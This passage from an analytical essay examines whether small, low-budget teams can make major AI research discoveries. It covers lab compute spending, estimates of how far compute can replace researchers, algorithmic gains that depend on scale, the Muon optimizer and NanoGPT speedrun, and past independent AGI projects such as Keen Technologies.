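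In the 1990s, he said, people with good ideas could run only tiny demonstrations, which convinced nobody. Now many groups have enough compute for a convincing test, and the field has "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". He concluded that research needs some compute, but not the largest amount. But he accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its rivals use the same approach.

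Patel objected that the transformer was not famous at first and that people adopted it as they saw it work at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how a group with fifty ideas could tell which one is the next transformer without a frontier lab's compute. Sutskever answered that his own company had raised $3 billion, and that its rivals spent their larger budgets largely on serving customers and developing products. That may be a good answer for his company, but it doesn't help someone without $3 billion. His historical examples also include only ideas that later proved successful, as do Barnett's list and Carmack's reading list.

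The frontier labs spend heavily on finding out which ideas will work. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports of documents shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The documents spread the research cost over several years. Epoch assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research spending in 2024, for a total of $5 billion on research and development. It estimated that the final training runs for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and other models OpenAI released or announced around that time cost about $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion is more than two thousand times the cost of the computation behind all 36 innovations on Barnett's list.

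When two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public in January 2026, they disclosed their own spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared all three:

| Company | R&D compute | Share for final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
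| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

Besides the search for new methods, "everything else" includes writing synthetic training data, training models that the companies never release and rehearsing for the final run. Experiments also use chips less efficiently, because the chips sit idle between runs and while people fix bugs. So only part of OpenAI's $4.5 billion paid for new ideas, and nobody outside the company knows how much. Still, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent more than $100 million beyond their final runs, even though they could learn from the work of OpenAI and others.

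Spending has since grown. OpenAI projected spending about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes in the third quarter of 2026. If only a tenth of that went to experiments, Anthropic spent nearly $1 billion on them in three months.

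Companies spend this much because they think experiments are useful, but they may get much less from the last billion dollars than from the first million. A lab in a race will pay a lot to learn something a month earlier. It also makes sense for the lab to spend tens of millions checking that a method won't fail in a final run that costs hundreds of millions. A small team that wants only to make and publish a discovery can skip much of this spending.

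But companies produced 29 of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the modern transformer-based LLM, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which have a great deal of compute. Those companies also pay the highest salaries, so we can't tell whether the compute or the people made the difference. The same article notes that a shortage of compute gives labs a reason to take risks on efficient methods, citing DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention as an example. DeepSeek was short of compute only by comparison, though. By Barnett's count, its experiments on that method used about 4,000 times as much computation as the experiments on the transformer.

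### What a cap on compute would prevent

Barnett wanted to find out whether governments could slow AI research by limiting compute. He considered two kinds of limit. A cap on operations might allow each researcher or company 10²¹ FLOP a month, counted by meters built into the chips or by a central cloud service. A cap on hardware might allow each one enough chips to perform 5,000 trillion operations per second, which is the capacity of five H100s.

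He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because about half of the innovations would have been possible under a strict cap of either kind. For the same reason, he doubts that American export controls on chips do much to slow it in rival countries. If the trend he found continues, caps at the median levels he projects for 2028 might slow progress. He thinks governments would need to combine caps with other measures, such as laws.

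Half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress, however, because Barnett counted the transformer the same as a better way of splitting words and did not try to estimate how much each method contributed. Some of the methods also mattered only because other people built enormous models with them. Under a strict worldwide cap, researchers could still have invented ways of training on thousands of chips, but nobody would have had enough chips to use them.

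*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It models the growth in AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and treats compute for experiments as the input that produces better algorithms. In this model, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. With human researchers added as a second input, the reduction is still about 45 per cent. But the result follows largely from the assumption that better algorithms come from more experiments, which is the point in dispute. Both this result and Barnett's could be right, because his evidence is about individual discoveries and the model is about the pace of the whole field. A few chips may be enough to make one discovery, even if the field would make fewer discoveries with less compute.

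### When compute is a bottleneck

People often call compute a "bottleneck" without saying what they mean. Economists can make the idea exact with a formula for how two inputs combine. Let *L* be the amount of research talent, *C* the compute available for experiments and *R* the research output. Then

R = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of talent, and ρ (rho), which is always less than 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), is 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent more compute per researcher.

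Suppose a frontier lab has one unit of talent and one of compute, that *a* is ½, and that a small team has a hundredth of the lab's compute. If ρ is ½, so that σ is 2, the formula becomes

R = (½√L + ½√C)²

The lab's output is 1. A small team with equal talent produces (0.5 + 0.05)², or 0.30. To match the lab, the team needs 3.6 times the lab's talent (√L = 1.9).

If ρ is −1, so that σ is ½, the formula becomes

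1/R = ½/L + ½/C

With a hundredth of the compute, the last term is 50, so the team's output can never reach 1/50 however talented it is.

| Small team's talent (lab = 1) | Output if σ = 2 | Output if σ = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% of the lab's | 1.98% |
| 3.6 | 100% | 1.99% |
| 100 | 2,550% | 2.00% |

In the strict sense, compute is a bottleneck when no amount of talent can raise output above some ceiling. This happens whenever ρ is negative, that is, when σ is below 1. The ceiling is (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times *C*, which is twice *C* in this example. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the team would need a hundred times the lab's talent to match the lab's output.

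The value of σ matters only when a team's talent is out of proportion to its compute. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so a team with a hundredth of the lab's talent and a hundredth of its compute produces a hundredth as much, whatever σ is. But σ does matter for the lone genius, whom believers imagine as having a lot of talent and little compute.

Even with a low limit on its output, a small team could make an important discovery. If the lab makes ten a year, a team limited to 2 per cent of the lab's output would average one every five years. That team could contribute to AGI, but it would be very unlikely to supply most of the ideas or stay ahead of the lab.

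### Attempts to measure it

For years nobody had measured σ for AI research, so people borrowed figures from other fields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI researchers citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that value and *a* at ½, the small team's ceiling would be about 5 per cent of the lab's output. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory may not need a machine for each job as a factory does.

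Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI directly, to learn whether AI researchers could keep speeding up AI research on a fixed number of chips. They collected salaries, staff numbers, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave 27 observations, each for one lab in one year. Then they looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to salaries.

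The labs had responded by buying so much more compute that compute took up a growing share of their budgets. We would expect this if compute can replace researchers, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, at 2.58.

Their other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Each operation has become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so fast that the price of such an experiment has risen faster than salaries. The labs kept paying for these experiments, as we would expect if nothing could substitute for them. This version gave an estimate of −0.10 for σ. The formula doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a team with 1 per cent of the lab's compute could never produce more than 1 per cent of its output.

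Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data. The middle column of this table uses their estimates for raw compute to show how much talent a team with 1 per cent of the lab's compute would need to match the lab, again with *a* = ½.

| Data | σ, raw compute | Talent needed | σ, frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | 3 times | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | 6 times | −0.77 |
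| DeepMind only | 2.30 | 3 times | −0.01 |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 | about 70,000 times | −0.13 |

They describe the results in the last row as qualitatively similar to the others, but 0.89 is below 1 and the other values are above it, which makes an enormous difference for a small team. Calculating the price of compute differently is enough to change the advice from hiring three times the talent to not bothering.

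The data are also poor, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This holds constant the number of frontier-size experiments a lab could run, which is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final training runs. The method also assumes that labs divide their money efficiently between chips and people, which companies growing this fast may not do.

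Neither author now treats the question as settled. A year later, both contributed to a review of the economics of AI research, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 estimates inconclusive and offers no better figure. The review suggests that labs give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published the following month, still lists a compute bottleneck as a possibility and leaves it to later research.

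Talent and compute are becoming harder to separate because labs now use AI for part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A small team can rent similar help and so have more talent than its size suggests. If σ is well above 1, that helps the team a good deal. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute for experiments will soon limit its progress, even if AI researchers are cheap.

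Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the model differ in how large a useful experiment has to be. A training run the size of Grok 4's costs about $700 million. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of that size, each one costs $700,000, and a team with $1 million can afford one. If a millionth is enough, each costs $700, and the team can afford about 1,400.

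## Whether methods found in small experiments matter at large scale

A $700 experiment helps a small team only if the result still holds in a model thousands of times larger. Some methods help by about the same factor at every model size, some work at only one size, and a few help more as models grow. This last group seems to account for most of the measured progress in training language models, which is a problem for anyone who can afford to train only small ones.

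### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a given loss and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

This definition allows f to vary with C. Suppose two new methods both give a gain of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, in a run that costs a fraction of a cent. The first also gives 2 at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the cheap test correctly predicted its gain at large scale. The second method's gain doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, so at 10²⁵ FLOP it is about 2,000. No single cheap run can distinguish the two methods. The inventor has to train models of several sizes and see whether the scaling laws for the old and new methods stay parallel or diverge.

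### Where eleven years of gains came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 published test results to estimate that the compute needed for a given performance had halved every eight or nine months since 2012, about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with the old and new methods side by side to find out which methods produced this gain.

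They began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and changed one component at a time. For each version they measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3. (A model with that loss is as unsure of the next word fragment as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones, so these were very poor models.)

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
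| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to mark word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | Under 1.05 |

The gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components to their 2017 versions at once, the model became only 1.33 times less efficient, compared with the 3.55 times expected from separate tests. They compare the separate tests to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T ever did, which would lead you to give the modern engine too much credit.

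Everything they tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, produced a combined 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each fragment of text, raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one fragment at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier fragment directly. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 million and 20.5 million. The best results at each level of compute fitted these two curves:

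Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 / C^0.093

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 / C^0.067

The larger exponent makes the Transformer's loss fall faster as compute increases. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. (Gundlach and colleagues give these thresholds as 3.4 and 2.5, because they subtract the 1.9 that no amount of compute removes.) Setting the two losses equal shows that this gain grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in C. The curves give a gain of about 77 when extended to the compute of 2017, the year the Transformer appeared.

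By contrast, a Transformer with its 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so the newer components in the table give roughly the same multiple at every size.

For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
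| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and each change's share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The first two changes together make up 88 per cent, and both help more as compute grows.

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data and other changes that Gundlach and colleagues left out may explain the rest. There may also be little left to explain, because the 22,000 may be about ten times too high. They cite an argument for this by Parker Whitfill, who worked on the estimates of how far compute can replace researchers, that the models with better methods also tended to have more compute.

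### How much weight the figures can bear

The largest Transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the usual rule. The 2023 figure is some 65,000 times that, and the reconstruction assumes that both curves continue unchanged over that range. Small errors in the exponents can therefore change the estimated gain a lot. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP at its measured value, and the total gain ranged from 485 to nearly 36,000. A cruder way of varying the difference gave a range of 17 to about 2 million.

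The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers well, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better training settings for LSTMs could narrow the gap or even change the slope.

Other evidence suggests gains that grow with compute matter even more than the reconstruction implies. The reconstruction counts mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which the gain grew with compute. One found a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other found 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, so their estimates of its size differ greatly.

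The figure of 3,360 could therefore easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The main conclusion is more certain, because the Transformer and the better balance between model size and training text accounted for most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

All of this concerns pretraining up to 2023 and leaves out the reinforcement learning that labs now use to teach models to reason. Forethought suspects that this method also depends heavily on scale. A model can learn from its successes only if it has some, and a very small model may never solve a hard problem. Nobody has measured this cleanly, but if it is right, someone training tiny models from scratch could have tried the method and reasonably given up.

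### What a small budget misses

If these results are right, people with little compute have benefited much less from new methods than the frontier labs have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give in ten years.

This weakens the argument that cheap models will catch up. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes that better methods multiply everyone's effective compute by 2.8 each year. In a later essay, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach puts that factor at 1.6 for models trained with about 10¹⁸ FLOP. With cheaper chips included, the poorer developer's effective compute would then grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of 3.9, so catching up would take longer.

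A researcher with a small budget could also miss a good method because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. The Transformer may be an example. Its fitted curve crosses the LSTM's at about 10¹³ FLOP, and below that the LSTM would do better. LeCun's three-day training run in 1989 used less than a twentieth of that compute. The curves may well not hold at such a small scale, but if they do, anyone who had compared the two designs on text with a 1989 workstation would have chosen the LSTM.

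Forethought argues that at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat a good LSTM, so a lab with a lot of compute would notice the Transformer's advantage without much insight. A researcher with little compute has to spot a promising method while its advantage is small, and when the established method it is compared with has had years of tuning.

But the experiments behind this were small. The final ones took three days on eight V100s, chips released in 2017. Based on peak speed, that equals about 70 hours on a single H100, which costs less than $150 at current prices. That was enough compute to detect that the two curves have different slopes.

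Researchers could have noticed the Transformer's advantage without the slopes. The advantage was already about eightfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and was much larger at the scale its inventors used. Their experiments would cost about $56 today. The Transformer is therefore a poor example of a discovery that only a large lab could have made, even though large labs have gained the most from it.

With hindsight, Gundlach and colleagues knew which two designs to compare, and they had years of published advice on how to train both. No such advice exists for a new design, and poor training settings can easily hide an eightfold gain. A small team can improve its chances by testing each idea at several sizes and tuning the old and new methods equally carefully, which multiplies the number of runs but keeps each one cheap.

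### A scaling law that small runs got wrong

Slopes measured in small models can also mislead. A lab with more compute has to decide how much to use on a bigger model and how much on more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI derived a rule for this from many fairly small training runs. Under their rule, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model with about 5.4 times as many parameters on only 1.9 times as much text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released a few months later, on fewer than two word fragments per parameter, which was very little text for a model of its size.

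In 2022 DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow about equally, each by a factor of roughly 3.2 when compute grows tenfold. Its model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments of text, or 20 per parameter. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model that was four times as large and had used about the same compute.

Gundlach and colleagues report that later researchers identified three causes of Kaplan's error. The models were small. The parameter count left out the table that turns word fragments into numbers, which is a large part of a small model but a tiny part of a large one. Every run also began with a warm-up of the same length, which took up too much of the short runs.

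Their formula for the cost of following Kaplan's rule, which takes DeepMind's as correct, shows why the error was hard to see:

| Compute for the run | Price today | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | $14 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | $140 | 1.2 |
| 10²² FLOP | $14,000 | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.4 million | About 18 |

At $14 a run, the two rules produce equally good models, so nobody could have chosen between them by comparing results. The Transformer's advantage, by contrast, was visible in the cheapest runs. At $1.4 million a run, using the wrong rule wastes more than 90% of the money.

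Still, OpenAI was already one of the best-funded labs when it made the mistake, which went uncorrected for two years. Two of the three causes were flaws of method that a careful team could have found in small runs, if it had thought to look. DeepMind's study used about $150,000 of computation at today's prices, which a start-up could afford but most individuals could not.

### Muon

Muon is the best evidence that small experiments can produce useful methods. A few people developed it for a public contest, and companies now use it to train some of the largest open models.

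Muon is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch of training text. The usual choice, AdamW, works out the adjustment for each parameter separately. But most of a network's parameters belong to matrices, large rectangular tables of numbers that transform one layer's output into the next layer's input. Muon adjusts each matrix as a whole, in three steps:

1. It keeps a running total of recent adjustments. The new total M is 0.95 times the old total plus the gradient, the matrix of changes that the latest batch calls for.
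2. It evens out the total. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe a set of independent directions and Σ lists how strongly the matrix acts along each. Muon replaces M with approximately UVᵀ, which has the same directions but makes them all equally strong.
3. It subtracts a small multiple of the result from the parameters.

The running total of recent gradients typically has a few strong directions and many weak ones. If the strongest has strength 10 and the weakest 0.1, an ordinary step would move the network a hundred times as far along the strongest as along the weakest. Muon moves it about equally far along both. Its inventors suspect that this helps because some of the weak directions carry rare but important information.

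Calculating U and V exactly would be slow on graphics chips, so Muon uses a shortcut called the Newton–Schulz iteration. The simplest version scales M down so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces M with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM. Each strength s becomes 1.5s − 0.5s³, so a strength of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then almost exactly 1. Muon uses a faster version that also needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics chips do extremely well. *muon muonclip* (2026) explains that the name Muon stands for MomentUm Orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz.

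Keller Jordan invented Muon and developed it with six collaborators. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report that it improves sample efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text, by more than 30 per cent, while each step takes less than 3 per cent longer. They built on earlier work, including the optimizer Shampoo, which also treats each matrix as a whole.

The contest is the NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan runs. Entrants train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The starting point in May 2024 was a program by Andrej Karpathy that took 45 minutes, or about $12 of chip time. The third record used Muon, which made training 1.35 times as fast, according to Jordan and colleagues. They don't say how many attempts failed, but even a thousand full runs would have cost no more than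 about $12,000.

The Chinese lab Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. By the usual rule, this training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much as a contest run in 2024. Moonshot had to modify the method because, in large runs, some of the scores that a Transformer uses to decide which earlier words matter grew large enough to risk destabilising training. Its version, MuonClip, scales down the parameters responsible whenever a score passes a set limit. The contest was very unlikely to reveal this problem because its small models train for minutes, and it took a company with a lot of compute to find and fix it. NVIDIA, which now supports Muon in its training software, lists Z.ai's GLM-5 as another leading open model trained with Muon.

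Muon therefore shows that a few people, with runs costing about $12 each, can find a method worth using at large scale. If its 1.35-fold gain held in a $700 million training run, it would save about $180 million, but nobody has shown publicly that it holds at that size. Companies with millions of dollars at stake have adopted Muon, which shows that they expect it to help, but not by how much.

A 1.35-fold gain is modest by the field's historical standards, though. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, all new methods together produce that much in three or four months. Gundlach and colleagues also found that switching between two older optimizers changed the amount of compute needed but hardly affected the slope. If Muon is similar, its gain is one of the constant gains, which are the easiest for a small team to find and trust but made up only a small part of the progress to 2023. Muon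 supports the mildest claim about small teams, that they can contribute one of many useful ideas.

### What the contest has produced since

By January 2025, entrants had cut the time from 45 minutes to about three. According to a comment on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the contest then seemed exhausted. But entrants kept setting records, and by March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 and brought the time down to 86 seconds.

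Much of this work applied ideas that others had already published. Of the 31-fold improvement up to that point, ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries account for a factor of about 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas for 3.0 and ideas invented in the contest for only 1.6. Inventions became more common after the first twenty records, once entrants had used up the obvious ideas to borrow. In May 2026 three classmates at Yale reached 81.2 seconds on chips provided through a university course. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) reports that they tried dozens of ideas that failed before finding one that saved 0.6 seconds. Muon is still the usual starting point on a separate track for optimizers. AI agents beat the human record on that track mainly by combining and tuning known methods, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026).

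The contest also provides some evidence on whether its methods work in larger models. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach finds that the accumulated improvements help a model with 1.5 billion parameters nearly as much as they help the contest's model, which has 124 million. That is encouraging, but the larger model is only about twelve times the size of the smaller one, and frontier models are far larger than both. None of the methods clearly helps more as models grow, and Jordan himself has said that some are unlikely to work in larger models. Because the contest fixes the model size and the target, it rewards settings that happen to suit that size.

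The latest record shows how hard such results can be to interpret. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (October 2026) reported cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a larger proportional improvement than all the records since January 2025 combined. The computer's ordinary processors had been mostly idle during the contest, so Brunborg used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion word fragments of training text. The table lists what most often came next after a given short sequence of fragments. The model receives these as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

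The table's results are most impressive on text that appears only a few times in the collection, such as passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*. A model without hints has a loss between 3.4 and 4.6 on these passages, and the hints reduce it to between 0.03 and 0.19. Brunborg says, however, that most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary phrases.

This clever idea from one person doesn't show that a frontier lab could train six times faster with it. A large model has already memorized many of the phrases that a small one has to look up, so the hints would probably help it less. Looking up a quotation is also different from learning to reason about it, and the contest's measure gives credit for both. The contest has a second track with a model of about 350 million parameters, where a test would cost only a few dollars. A much smaller improvement there would be an early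 sign that the method does not scale, though a good result would still leave the largest models untested.

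## What low-budget projects have achieved

Muon and the speedrun records improved the kind of model that large labs already build. Other small groups have tried different approaches to AGI, usually because they thought the mainstream one was mistaken. None has achieved AGI, but a few have produced something useful, and in 2025 two very small networks beat much larger models on a well-known reasoning test.

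### Projects from before the boom

In 2000, at age 20, Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a "seed AI", the starting version of the self-improving machine he later debated with Hanson. Two donors, Brian and Sabine Atkins, supplied most of the early money. The institute guessed that its AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. It started a programming language called Flare for the project but never finished it. Yudkowsky then concluded that a self-improving AI would be dangerous unless its makers first knew how to give it the right goals, and the institute turned to that problem instead. It never got far enough with the seed AI to test whether the design would work.

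The mathematician Ben Goertzel made more progress but also spent more money. His company Webmind raised about $20 million in the late 1990s, hired more than a hundred people and collapsed in 2001. In the mid-2000s he argued that a superhuman AI could be ten years away "if we really, really try". He took his ideas to OpenCog, an open-source project launched in 2008, which combined logic, evolving programs and other methods around a shared store of knowledge. OpenCog relied on grants and volunteers until 2017, when a related venture, SingularityNET, raised $36 million by selling digital tokens. Researchers used parts of OpenCog to analyse genetic data and to help robots hold conversations. OpenCog never became generally intelligent, and its developers have since started rewriting it.

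Peter Voss, who helped popularise the term AGI, founded Adaptive AI in 2001 with about a dozen staff and largely his own money. He too expected AGI to take years rather than decades. By the end of the 2000s he was selling a system that answered telephone calls for businesses, and his later company, Aigo, sells chatbots.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer, co-founded Numenta in 2005 to work out the algorithm of the cortex and put it into software. This is close to what Byrnes expects somebody to do eventually. Hawkins paid for much of Numenta's work himself. In almost twenty years, Numenta published an interesting theory of the cortex, sold software that spots unusual patterns in data, and found ways to run ordinary neural networks faster. In 2024, Hawkins's research moved into an open project with support from the Gates Foundation.

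None of the four relied on large neural networks trained by backpropagation, the approach that became dominant. More money probably would not have saved Webmind, which had about as much as Carmack later raised. But it is hard to judge how good the ideas were, because all four projects began when a desktop computer was far too slow to train anything like a modern LLM. Even a good learning algorithm might have looked just as disappointing on that hardware.

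### Carmack's twenty million dollars

Carmack started with faster hardware and modern deep learning. He had enough money to pay for his own research for the rest of his life, but found that he wasn't committing himself to it. In August 2022 he raised $20 million for his company, Keen Technologies, from outside investors including Sequoia Capital and the founders of Stripe and Shopify. According to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022), he thought that risking other people's money would make him more disciplined.

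If Keen spent $20 million entirely on chips at $2 an hour, it would get about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is nearly fifty times the computation a brain does in childhood, taken as 3 × 10²³ FLOP, but only about one thirty-fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. Keen could therefore afford to train a brain-like AI if it knew how, but not to compete on LLMs.

Carmack never promised his investors a breakthrough. In early 2023 he told Dallas Innovates that he saw a 60 per cent chance of somebody's AI showing clear signs of general intelligence by 2030. He put the chance that he would be the one to work it out at "a couple percent". Since he thought AGI would be worth trillions, he considered this a good bet. Two per cent of one trillion dollars is $20 billion, a thousand times what he had raised. (The sum assumes that the discoverer would collect the whole trillion, which seems unlikely if a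 frontier lab could copy the method within months.)

Carmack also thought his work was worth doing even if he didn't succeed. The large labs all hired from the same pool of academics and kept releasing near-copies of each other's products within months. Researchers who train neural networks often start from several random points, in case one leads nowhere, and Carmack saw himself as one of the field's random starting points. He also worried about commercial "off-ramps", products lucrative enough to distract a company from the harder problem. He turned down a former Oculus partner's invitation to start a business generating content for video games, though he thought it almost certain to reach a billion-dollar valuation.

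In 2023 Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", joined John Carmack at Keen Technologies. Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack's Keen Technologies Partners To Speed Development of Artificial General Intelligence* reports that they aimed to have a prototype showing "AGI signs of life" by 2030. By 2025 Keen had six researchers, including Carmack and Sutton.

### A robot that plays Atari

Carmack reported on his progress in May 2025 at a conference in Edmonton run by the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. His slides, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, list what he considered his missteps. He worked at too low a level, presumably by writing basic software that he could have taken from free libraries. He started with games for the Sega Master System, a 1980s console, before switching to Atari games, on which other researchers had published years of results to compare with. He also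 planned to have his programs learn from endless video, which he later decided could wait, and he "avoided larger experiments too long".

That last admission matters because Carmack is the best-known advocate of doing this research cheaply. The slides don't give the size of the experiments he should have run, but they would surely have been tiny compared with a frontier lab's, since Keen had only $20 million. He had enough money for bigger experiments but put them off, so a preference for small experiments can slow a researcher down even when there is money for larger ones.

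The main result Carmack presented was a robot that learned to play Atari games on a real console-style controller. It used reinforcement learning, with points in the game as its reward. Researchers normally do this in a simulation that pauses while the program chooses an action, but Carmack objected that the real world doesn't pause. His company, Keen, pointed a camera at a screen showing the game and used motors to move the joystick. The program ran on a laptop with a 16-gigabyte version of the RTX 4090. It did all its learning while the game was running and chose one action for every four frames.

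Reading the score off the screen was the hardest part, so the team built a small device that displays the reward as a machine-readable tag. The joysticks and motors also wore out. Some of the best game-playing programs did badly once Keen added a delay between seeing the screen and moving the joystick, though simpler methods still worked. The robot learned to play decently after a few hours, and Carmack thought human-level scores looked feasible, "especially if talking to a remote big GPU".

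*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a sturdier version that used a desktop computer instead of the laptop. Javed and colleagues say it cost under $1,000 to build, presumably without the computer. The system takes about 165 milliseconds to respond, roughly as long as a person. It learned six games, with four or five runs of each, in about 145 hours without anyone touching it, so a typical run lasted five or six hours. When the researchers transferred what one robot had learned to another of the same design, even slight differences between the two could make the second robot play much worse. They conclude that robots need to keep learning while they operate.

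This is good, careful work for a team of that size, but it offers a test bench rather than a new theory of learning, and its learning method mostly combines known parts. DeepMind's programs played Atari games from the raw image in 2013 and had beaten a standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set by 2020, though in simulation and after far more practice.

The slides also describe an unsolved problem. A person who has played a hundred arcade games learns the next one faster, but a network trained on many games often learns a new one more slowly than an untrained network. To measure this, Carmack proposed a benchmark in which one program plays eight games in turn, three times through, without being told which game it is playing. At 400,000 frames per turn, the full test takes about 44 hours of play, so an individual could afford to run it. A program that got steadily better at learning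 new games would be real progress towards his artificial toddler, but Keen has not announced one.

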